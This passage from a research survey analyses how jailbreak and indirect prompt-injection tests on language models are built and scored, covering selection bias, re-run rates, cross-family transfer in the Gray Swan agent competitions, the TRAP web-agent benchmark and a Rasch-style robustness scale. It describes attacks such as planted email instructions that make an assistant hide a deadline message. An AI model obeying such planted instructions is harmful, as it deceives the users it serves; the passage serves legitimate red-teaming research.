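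Choosing a judge from an unrelated family avoids this problem but not others. Kumarappan and colleagues used a Gemini judge for a secondary score in *DevBench* because no Google model was among the nine tested. The judge gave Mistral Medium 3.5 the highest score, 9.22 out of 10, and GPT-5.5 only 6.11, although GPT-5.5 passed the hidden checks more often (43.5% versus 32.1%). The judge was rating relevance and helpfulness, so its scores didn't have to match the pass rates, but a reader who took them as a measure of correctness would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

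## What happens when tests are chosen because one model failed them?

Attack messages are easy to generate, so testers often produce far more than they need and keep the ones that a chosen model failed. This avoids filling a test set with messages that every model resists. But the kept messages partly reflect that one model's behaviour, so a score on them can't be interpreted in the same way as a score on an ordinary sample. This distortion is called the selection effect.

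Suppose a developer tries 1,000 messages on the shop assistant and keeps the 125 that get it to reveal the discount code. Some of these messages exploit a fault particular to the underlying model, perhaps that it tends to comply when told one kind of story. A model without that fault will do better on the set, even if it has just as many faults elsewhere. Other messages are in the set by luck, since a message that works one time in twenty may happen to work the one time the developer tries it.

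Sending the same messages to the same assistant again separates the two causes. Most of the messages that succeeded by luck will fail the second time, while most of those that exploit a real fault will succeed again.

### Questions filtered by one model

The founding study of this problem, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used language-understanding questions rather than attacks. It took four question sets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. In two of the sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about common sense.

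To filter a set, Phang and colleagues gave the adversary a little training on the task and extracted its internal representation of each question, which is a list of numbers. They then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data to answer the questions from those numbers alone. They discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more dropped out. They used 18 adversaries, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were widely used language models at the time. The same 18 base models, trained separately on the full task, then answered the remaining questions.

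The filtered questions were harder for nearly every model, not just for the adversary, and stronger adversaries generally left harder sets. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

However, the ranking of the models depended on which adversary did the filtering, most strongly on the two sentence-pair sets. On the common-sense questions, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied with the adversary.

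Models were also at an extra disadvantage when the adversary shared their base model. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set its own base model had filtered. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking of 18, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues suggest that chance could explain the unstable rankings. If most questions in a set are too hard for every model, the models are close to guessing. After strong filtering, scores on the sentence-pair sets all lay between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. I find this convincing for the general reshuffling, but it doesn't explain the penalty for a shared base model. Noise alone would push strong models down the ranking and weak ones up, whereas here the strong models fell and no weak model rose.

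Chance failures are also unlikely to explain the penalty, because the tested model was a separately trained copy of the adversary. It would not repeat the adversary's accidental mistakes, but it could share weaknesses that came from the base model.

Choosing questions this way also favoured ones with doubtful answers. Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the questions it got wrong. Such questions may be subtle, ambiguous or mislabelled. Attack tests can have the same problem when a judge decides which messages succeeded. If the judge wrongly marks a harmless reply as a breach, the message that produced it is added to the test set as a successful attack.

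Phang and colleagues found similar signs in questions people wrote to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds of one such set, ANLI, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large. Most models did about as well as guessing on these questions, but a newly trained RoBERTa-Large did clearly worse, which a model can do only if it is systematically wrong. However, only two of the models in the study had served as adversaries for the human-written sets, and Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

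They advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models on such sets, and not to use the adversary to measure how hard a set is. They also suggest filtering with several adversaries, which might spread the penalty across them but would take more resources and still favour questions with doubtful answers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, do something similar in a current safety test. They screen candidate harmful requests on several systems and have people review them, so no single model's failures determine which requests are included.

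The 2021 models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained to choose among fixed answers, so the penalty for chat models may be a different size.

### Does the penalty reach the selecting model's relatives?

A more recent benchmark, *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026), tests whether models can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote the sentences and ran each through five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified only if at least two of the five misjudged it. Other linguists then checked the sentences. Burkert and colleagues ranked them by how many of the five models had misjudged them and kept the hardest, 100 per language.

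The panel deliberately excludes the strongest models. Their families compete for the top places on the leaderboard, and choosing sentences to fit their particular weaknesses would have made the benchmark look harder than it is. The two-model rule has a similar purpose, since a sentence that only one model gets wrong may depend on a quirk of that model.

The panel models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its highest-scoring next word, so their answers hardly change between runs. Any penalty for the panel's families should therefore come mostly from shared faults rather than luck.

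To measure it, Burkert and colleagues left out one family at a time. For Meta, they kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the four panel models from other families. These sentences would have qualified even if Llama 4 Maverick had never been on the panel. They scored every model again on this smaller set and calculated

shift = average change for Meta's models − average change for all other models

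Subtracting the other models' change corrects for the smaller set being easier or harder in general. A positive shift means the original selection had put Meta's models at a disadvantage.

The benchmark scores models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement, 0 for guessing and −1 for getting every sentence wrong. The best model reaches only 0.36, and Burkert and colleagues advise against treating gaps below 0.05 as real differences in rank.

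| Family | Panel member | Sentences kept (of 3,000) | Shift, all the family's models | Shift, relatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.113 | +0.116 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.069 | +0.058 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.068 | +0.068 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.022 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.014 | – |

The last column excludes the panel member itself. For xAI the two figures are the same because its panel member, Grok 4.1 Fast, is not on the leaderboard, so the whole shift comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Both scored lower because Grok 4.1 Fast was used in choosing the sentences, even though they were not.

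This is good evidence that a selection penalty can spread through a family, but the size of the penalty is less certain than it looks in the table. Meta has only two models on the leaderboard, so its figure for relatives describes a single model. Burkert and colleagues' error margins account for the choice of sentences but not for the small number of relatives. For Meta's relative, the 95% interval runs from 0.090 to 0.144, but another Llama model might have had quite a different value.

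The comparison group also exaggerates the shift somewhat. Any sentence that drops out of Meta's smaller set had fooled at most one of the other four panel models. Relatives of those four are included in "all other models". They probably did well on the dropped sentences too, so their scores fall when those sentences are removed. Comparing with families that had no model on the panel, such as Anthropic's and Mistral's, would avoid this.

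OpenAI's slightly negative shift is a counterexample. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and most of the OpenAI models on the leaderboard belong to the much later GPT-5 series. Perhaps these newer models no longer share many of GPT-4o's faults, but the benchmark can't be used to confirm this because its panel included only one OpenAI model.

Burkert and colleagues also tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that had not made it into the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 on the benchmark and 0.68 on these sentences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.36 and 0.94. The low benchmark scores therefore come mostly from choosing the hardest sentences. Burkert and colleagues restricted the comparison set to sentences that had fooled at most one panel model, which selects for easy sentences, although they describe the set as free of adversarial selection. On an unselected sample, the models would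 probably score somewhere in between.

### How many of the kept attacks worked by luck?

Chat models usually run at settings that make their answers vary, so a failure is better described by a probability than by a yes or no. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request. Measured this way, the attack success rate was 50% according to a Qwen3 judge, and repeated sampling could produce unsafe answers to requests that a model had at first refused. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

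If each attack has its own probability p of succeeding on one attempt, we can calculate how many kept attacks should succeed again. Let E[p] be the average of p over all the attacks tried. With N attacks, about N × E[p] succeed on the first attempt and enter the set. If attempts are independent, an attack succeeds twice running with probability p², so about N × E[p²] attacks succeed both times. The re-run rate is the second number divided by the first:

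expected re-run rate = E[p²] ÷ E[p]

Suppose that 900 of the developer's 1,000 messages have a 5% chance of working and the other 100 have an 80% chance:

| Messages tried | Chance of success | Succeed once and are kept | Succeed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.05 | 45 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 on average | 125 | 66.25 |

All 125 kept messages succeeded on the run that selected them, but only about 66 of them, or 53%, succeed when sent again. The assistant has exactly the same weaknesses in both runs, but more than a third of the kept messages are weak ones that happened to work the first time.

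Suppose the developer tries the 125 messages on a second model that has the same probability of failing on each message as the first. It too will fail on about 53% of them. Someone who compares this with 100% will conclude that the second model lacks nearly half of the weaknesses, although the two models are equally weak. The fair baseline for transfer is therefore the first model's re-run rate.

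At the other extreme, the second model could have the same average failure rate but share none of the first model's particular weaknesses, so that beating one model is no guide to beating the other. It would then fail on 12.5% of the kept messages, just as it does on the whole pool. If q is a message's probability of beating the second model, both cases follow from one formula:

expected transfer rate = E[p × q] ÷ E[p]

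In this example, a transfer rate of 40% would be a strong sign of shared weaknesses, because it is about two-thirds of the way from 12.5% to 53%. Reporting it as "only 40% transferred" would suggest the opposite.

A second model can still fail more often than the re-run rate. If it is easier to break, it could fail on 30% of the weak messages and 95% of the strong ones. It would then fail on about 72% of the kept set, compared with 53% for the model used to select it.

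The result depends heavily on the rule for keeping a message. If the developer tries each message up to ten times and keeps it after any success, the set includes about 361 of the 900 weak messages along with all 100 strong ones, and the re-run rate falls to 21%. If the developer requires two successes in a row, the set has only about 66 messages, but the re-run rate is 77%. A published set of "successful attacks" could have been built under either rule, and its transfer rates are hard to interpret without knowing which.

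Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse when it affects leaderboards. The model in first place is usually good and also somewhat lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a test that splits a benchmark's tasks in half at random, selects models on one half and scores them on the other. Since the second half wasn't used for selection, the luck that helped a model win does not carry over. Re-running the selected attacks removes this luck in the same way, using new attempts instead of new tasks, as long as the estimate of an attack's reliability excludes the attempt that got it selected.

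However, re-running the kept messages on the same assistant corrects only for failures that happened by chance. If the messages exploit faults that other models lack, they will produce the same failures again. The tester has to try them on other models to find out whether those models share the faults.

### Repeating successful attacks in practice

The largest set of repeats comes from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran each one once more against the models in the competition, including the model it had succeeded against.

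Many of the attacks failed when re-run on their own source model. Dziemian and colleagues report re-run success rates of at least 50% for the Claude and GPT families, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, and treat these as relatively high. So if a source model's attacks had a re-run rate of 50% and a transfer rate of 45%, they would work almost as well on the other model as on their source model.

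The formula also helps explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break, failing on 0.5% of attempts, yet the attacks that did beat it succeeded again at least half the time. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance, only 0.5% of the successful attacks would have worked again. A repeat rate of 50% means that most attempts had almost no chance, while a few attacks worked fairly reliably. A low overall success rate can hide such attacks. The estimate for this model is rough because it rests on 44 attacks, each repeated once. Its standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for the 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

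Some of the failed repeats may be due to the judge rather than the agent. In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it kept the attack hidden from the user, and the attack counted as successful only if every score exceeded 7. An agent could carry out the harmful action both times, yet the attack could count as successful only once because the second reply, or the judge's score for it, was slightly different.

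Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured how much a judge can add to the variation. When they counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, the success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. For one attack method it fell from 96% to 80%. The decline disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge. The figures are imprecise because the evaluation set had only ten requests, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. But the rate fell in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, and the ranking of the attack methods did not change.

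A judge at temperature 0 gives repeatable verdicts, but it can make the same mistake every time. For comparing a transfer rate with a re-run rate, using the same judge and settings for both matters more than setting the temperature to 0. The judge's random errors then lower both rates, instead of making only the second model look more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a single repeat may be unreliable and would have preferred several, but the competition was too large for that to be practical. With hundreds of attacks from one source, repeating each once is enough for a fair estimate of how often they work again on average. It can't identify which attacks are dependable, because an attack that works half the time is as likely to pass its one repeat as to fail it.

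## Do weaknesses found in one model family appear in others?

The competition behind these repeats also tested whether attacks carry over from one model family to another. Its attacks were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

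### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI systems, held the competition and published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action the agent had to take, which is more than most real attackers know. The website hid the models' names but let participants move freely between models and scenarios.

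Dziemian and colleagues chose the 2,679 attacks for the re-run by sampling up to nine successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran the attacks against the 13 models in the contest and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. Four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks.

These are the main results from the transfer matrix:

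| Source model | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (re-run rate) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | above 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked in 44% to 81% of attempts against each of the other models, whichever company made it. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL often worked on other vulnerable models but almost never on the two strongest Claude models. Dziemian and colleagues have published 95 of the 276 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, all of which failed on every proprietary model.

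A rate of 0% out of 276 attacks means that at most one succeeded. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of the live attempts against it, a rate that would give between one and two successes in 276 attacks. The result is therefore about what one would expect if success against Qwen3 VL had no bearing on success against Opus 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 was the only other source model whose attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. Anthropic makes both, so their shared family could explain this, but Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the hardest models to break, failing on 1.0% of live attempts, which could explain it too. Sharing a family was not enough for a high transfer rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same family and failed on 1.3% of live attempts, but its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 no more than 10% of the time.

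### Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest and in the re-run

In the live contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model, failing on 8.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. In the re-run, Gemini failed on 45% of the attacks, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, at 2.5%.

All the rates are higher in the re-run because every attack in it had already succeeded against some model. Gemini's better relative standing probably has several causes, which Dziemian and colleagues don't separate. The live rate comes from people attacking Gemini itself, but only 344 of the 2,679 attacks in the re-run came from those attempts. The live rate also depends on how participants divided their attempts among scenarios. Gemini failed on 16.2% of attempts in scenarios where the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard,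 almost double its rate in scenarios with ordinary tools. The re-run used at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so no single scenario could dominate the results.

The scoring also differed. Contest participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to ask for a verdict, and attempts they never submitted counted as failures. The re-run did not include this step.

The live figure is therefore the better guide to how easily a persistent attacker can break Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the re-run figure is the better guide to how exposed it is to attacks people made for other models.

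The re-run figures include each model's own attacks, which matters most for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% represents about 67 successful attacks, at least 22 of which came from its own 44 attacks. Attacks from other sources therefore succeeded against it at most about 1.7% of the time. The correction for Gemini is small. If its own attacks succeeded in 60% of re-runs, removing them would lower its rate from 45% to about 43%.

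### Limits of the matrix

The row with the most striking result has the fewest attacks, only 44. With that many, a measured rate of 44% has a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 59%. The attacks also come from few scenarios, since participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those 13 scenarios are easy to attack on any model, part of the high transfer rate is due to the scenarios rather than the attacks. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenarios would separate these effects, but the published matrix pools the scenarios.

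Participants could also reuse successful attacks. Someone might develop an attack on Qwen3 VL, try it on several other models and finally succeed with it against Opus 4.5. The attack would then appear in Opus 4.5's row, even though the participant had already refined it on the models to which it "transfers". Dziemian and colleagues removed identical texts only when they targeted the same model in the same scenario, and they acknowledge that reuse may inflate the transfer rates.

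A few people also heavily influenced the data. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote a group of 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Gemini 3 Pro provides a partial check because nobody could attack it during the contest. It failed on 16% of all attacks in the re-run, but on at least 44% of those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5. Reuse can't explain all of that difference, though the choice of scenarios might.

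The averages over all 2,679 attacks mostly reflect attacks built using weaker models. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1) were the source of 54% of the attacks, and Opus 4.5 was the source of 1.6%. The strong models would probably have higher failure rates if every source had contributed the same number of attacks, since they were more vulnerable to attacks built using other strong models.

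The organisers switched off reasoning for most of the models and asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. Kimi K2 failed on 35% of the attacks without reasoning and 30% with it. That is only one model, but it suggests that the rates could differ in normal use. The matrix also doesn't cover complete products with guard models around them.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had found a similar pattern a year earlier. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded. Participants could attack directly through the chat or indirectly. The researchers then ran 4,700 selected attacks against 19 models.

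Attacks that had worked against more robust models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again transferred more widely. Less robust models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from many sources. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the platform's results, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks work across different models.

The 2025 matrix also showed high transfer between models from the same developer, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. One reusable attack was more effective on Gemini models than on two models from other families. It succeeded in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Gemini models, and still succeeded in 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

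The two competitions are not independent tests, because the same company ran both on the same platform, and participants in 2025 could probably reuse attacks from one model on another. A test with fixed attacks avoids that problem.

### Identical tests for six models

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 630 tests to six models acting as web agents. The agents worked on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each test combined one of 18 ordinary tasks with one of 35 persuasive texts planted on the page, and the agent failed if it clicked the button or link in the text. Clicks are easy to record, so no judge model was necessary.

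Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones, so an attacker could develop attacks on the strongest model and expect them to work on the rest.

The gap between the two averages is less informative than it looks. GPT-5 failed 80 tests and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273, including 71 that GPT-5 also failed. The transfer rate is therefore 71/80, or 89%, from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1, and 71/273, or 26%, in the other direction. The numerator is 71 in both cases, so the rates differ only because DeepSeek-R1 failed more tests.

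A fairer measure of shared weakness compares the overlap with what chance would produce:

overlap ratio = share of tests that beat both models ÷ (share that beat A × share that beat B)

The ratio is 1 if A's failures are unrelated to B's, and it is the same in both directions. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 it is about 2. DeepSeek-R1 failed 89% of the tests that GPT-5 failed, compared with 43% of all tests. GPT-5 failed 26% of the tests that DeepSeek-R1 failed, compared with 13% of all tests.

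The published percentages give the same comparison for the other models:

| Model | Fails on all 630 tests | Fails on the 80 that beat GPT-5 | GPT-5 fails on the tests that beat this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 74% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 79% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 89% | 26% |

Each of the six models was far more likely to fail tests that GPT-5 had failed than an average test. This is good evidence that weaknesses overlap across families, because nobody had adapted the tests to any of the six. There is little sign that models in GPT-5's own family share more of its weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, failed the 80 tests that GPT-5 had failed about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a similar overall failure rate.

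Part of the overlap arises because buttons were far more effective than links, and 77 of the 80 tests GPT-5 failed used a button. If half of all the tests used buttons, as the alternating design suggests, DeepSeek-R1 failed about 61% of the button tests and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 36%. The failure rates of 89% and 90% are still high against those baselines, but the excess for DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller.

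A high outgoing transfer rate doesn't prove that a model has good defences. Attacks built using Llama 4 Maverick transferred to other models at an average rate of 70%, second only to those built using GPT-5, and the model itself failed on only 17% of the tests. But it completed 22% of the ordinary tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so it may have avoided many of the planted buttons because it was a poor web agent.

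### How a transfer ratio can exceed 1

Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse, often uses a different measure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments, used 13 published attack methods to write prompts against four source models. They then tried the prompts on three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and calculated

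γ = η ÷ α

α is the share of prompts that succeed on the source model, and η is the share of the same prompts that succeed on the target. The transfer rate used so far counts only attacks that succeed on the source, so it can't exceed 100%. The ratio γ also counts prompts that fail on the source but succeed on the target.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 prompts beat the source. The target fails on 16 of those 20 and on 24 of the other 80, or 40 in all. The transfer rate is 16/20, or 80%, but γ is 40%/20%, or 2. In general,

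γ = t + u × (1 − α) ÷ α

where t is the transfer rate and u is the target's failure rate on prompts that the source withstood. The second term grows quickly when α is small, so a well-defended source can produce a high γ even if few of its successful attacks transfer.

Three methods, DrAttack (2.62), PAIR (1.34) and Flip (1.32), had an average γ above 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source has better safety training than the target, which fits the formula. But a high γ doesn't make an attack dangerous. DrAttack succeeded on only 11% of tries against the three targets, while LLM-Adaptive, with a γ of just 0.46, had the highest success rate on them, at 43%.

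Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to source models on which attacks rarely succeed. In the survey's main tests, DrAttack succeeded on 2.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49.5% against DeepSeek-v3. If its prompts worked on 11.4% of tries against the targets regardless of source, γ would be 4.6 for Claude and 0.23 for DeepSeek-v3. The average over all four sources would be about 1.5, even though three of the four ratios would be below 1.

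Xu and colleagues report γ only as an average for each method, so it can't show which model families share weaknesses. Two of the three target models, a Qwen and a Llama, also have a related model among the source models.

### Equal averages with different weaknesses

The survey's main tests are more useful for comparing families. Xu and colleagues ran each method afresh against ten models, so the results show whether a method carries over, even if the exact wording doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average failure rate, but they failed against different methods:

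| Attack method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 79.5% | 27.0% |
| CipherChat | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| PAIR | 14.0% | 54.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 1.0% | 64.0% |
| Average of all 13 methods | 23.2% | 23.6% |

Which of two models is more robust can therefore depend on the attack. Someone who tested only with GPTFuzzer would rank Claude far above Gemini, and someone who used only ReNeLLM would do the opposite.

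The failure rates in the table can change greatly with a different set of harmful requests. On a second set, Claude's failure rate was 36% for ReNeLLM and 18% for GPTFuzzer, a much smaller gap than on the first set. Xu and colleagues give no Gemini results for the second set. Other models changed even more between the two sets. Qwen2.5-Max's failure rate under LLM-Adaptive rose from 0% to 74%, while DeepSeek-v3's under GPTFuzzer fell from 88.5% to 12%. A difference between two families on one method may therefore depend heavily on the requests.

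### What a result on one family predicts

The TRAP results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 can be arranged to show what each model's result predicts about the other:

| | DeepSeek-R1 fails | DeepSeek-R1 withstands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 fails | 71 | 9 |
| GPT-5 withstands | 202 | 348 |

An attack that works on the stronger model is very likely to work on the weaker one too. DeepSeek-R1 failed 71 of 80 such tests. The competition supports the same prediction for a wider range of models, but with a lower and less certain success rate of 44–81%.

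Whether an attack that beats a weaker model is likely to beat a stronger one depends on how much stronger the second model is. GPT-5 failed on 26% of the tests that beat DeepSeek-R1, twice its usual rate. Opus 4.5 failed on almost none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL. A long list of successful attacks on a weak model can therefore be almost useless for predicting how a much stronger one will do.

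An attack that fails against a weaker model is unlikely to work against a stronger one. GPT-5 failed only 9 of the 357 tests that DeepSeek-R1 withstood, or 2.5%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 202 of the 550 tests that GPT-5 withstood, or 37%. If the online shop moved its assistant from a strong model to a cheaper and more vulnerable one, the old model's clean test record would be little reassurance about the new one.

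These predictions apply to attacks whose wording stays the same. The comparison of Claude and Gemini suggests that when two models are about equally strong, or when an attacker can adapt to the new model, results on one family poorly predict which attack methods will break the other.

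## Why do some weaknesses transfer and others not?

In both the competition and the TRAP tests, attacks that beat a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too, while attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a much stronger one. This one-way pattern can arise even if no model family has weaknesses of its own.

### One scale for attacks and models

Suppose every attack has a strength and every model a robustness, both on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters:

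P(success) = σ(strength − robustness)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which reverses the logit used earlier and turns any number into a probability. In education research this equation is called the Rasch model and places pupils and exam questions on one scale. For two models with robustness 3 and 0, it gives these chances of success:

| | Model with robustness 3 | Model with robustness 0 |
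|---|---|---|
| Attack of strength 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Attack of strength 0 | 5% | 50% |

Suppose testers try 100 attacks of strength 3 and 900 of strength 0 once on each model. About 93 succeed against the robust model, 545 against the weak one and 69 against both. The transfer rate is 69/93, or 74%, from the robust model to the weak one and 69/545, or 13%, in the other direction, even though neither model has a weakness that the other lacks.

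A tester can estimate the gap in robustness between two models without knowing how strong any attack is. For every attack, the chance of beating only the weaker model is e^gap times the chance of beating only the stronger one. In the TRAP tests, 202 attacks beat only DeepSeek-R1 and 9 beat only GPT-5, so the estimated gap is ln(202/9), or about 3.1. This makes the gap of 3 in the invented example realistic.

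Two models aren't enough to test the explanation, because some gap will fit any pair of counts. But if there is only one scale, the gap between two models should be the same for every kind of attack. Gaps should also add up, so if A is 2 units more robust than B, and B is 1 unit more robust than C, A should be 3 units more robust than C.

### Stronger attacks or more general faults?

Dziemian and colleagues interpret the competition's results differently, suggesting that attacks on robust models exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following", while attacks on weak models often use simpler methods that fail on stronger ones. The transfer matrix fits this view, but it fits a single scale just as well.

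To separate these two explanations, researchers could match attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks developed on Qwen3 VL so that both groups succeed equally often on several reference models, then try both groups on new models. If only strength matters, the two groups should do equally well. If the Opus attacks exploit more general faults, they should do better, especially on models unlike the reference models.

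The experiment would need many repeats of each attack on each model, as well as attacks that failed, and the competition's re-run had neither.

The organisers' analysis of techniques gives some support to their view. One technique was especially effective on both Claude and GPT models, while the open-weight models, which were generally weaker, were more susceptible to other techniques. This difference seems more closely related to the models' robustness than to their family. However, participants chose which techniques to use on which models, and a few very active people could have produced much of the pattern.

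### What a single scale leaves unexplained

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted the Rasch model to nine open-weight models from four families. For their test of harmful requests, they combined requests with known jailbreak techniques to make 293 prompts, and collected 40 answers per prompt from each model.

The order of the prompts by strength was very stable. Leaving out one model and refitting the scale never brought the rank correlation with the original order below 0.992. Some of that agreement is automatic, because both fits shared eight of the nine models. A stricter comparison used data simulated from a single scale. Across the harmful requests and three other kinds of test, leaving out a model moved the estimates of difficulty 2.5 to 3.6 times as far in the real data as in the simulated data.

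Wang and colleagues also searched for prompts that a particular model would withstand about half the time, and compared the scale's predictions with the results. For harmful requests, the typical error was between 16 and 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Chance variation in 40 answers would produce an error of about 8 points. The error was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the scale predicted would withstand its selected prompts 83% of the time, rather than about half.

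These errors are evidence that models have particular weaknesses, but probably overstate how large those weaknesses are on ordinary tests. This is the selection effect again, since the search kept prompts based on one model's answers.

Models that accept images as well as text also differ in which changes to an attack affect them most. According to *MMJailBench* (2026), reframing a request changed the attack success rate by more than 80 percentage points on some models, while others were affected more by which part of the input carried the instruction.

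A single scale could still explain why the same change to an attack has a larger effect on one model than on another. Raising an attack's strength from 0 to 3 adds 64 points to its success rate on a model with robustness 1.5, but less than 5 points on a model with robustness 6. A single scale is harder to reconcile with a reversal, where reframing has a larger effect than changing the carrier on one model and a smaller effect on another. If reframing adds more strength, it should have the larger effect on every model.

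The competition had a similar reversal. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often on agents with ordinary tools (4.8%) than on agents that operate a screen (3.1%), but for Opus 4.5 the rates were 0.6% with ordinary tools and 1.1% with a screen. This is weaker evidence because people wrote different attacks for different models.

Korgul and colleagues avoided that problem by giving every model the same tests. Appeals to authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-5 was most vulnerable to claims about what other people do and to appeals to consistency. So GPT-OSS-120B shared its greatest weakness with another company's model but not with GPT-5, which is also from OpenAI. But GPT-5 failed only 80 tests, an average of about 11 for each of the seven persuasion principles, so the ranking of those principles for GPT-5 could easily change if the tests were repeated.

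If a single scale of robustness explained transfer, attacks should also succeed at least as often on a weaker model as when re-run on their source model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least 50% of the time when re-run on it, but only 44% of the time on one of the weaker models. With 44 attacks, a difference of that size could be chance.

### Similar representations and shared weaknesses

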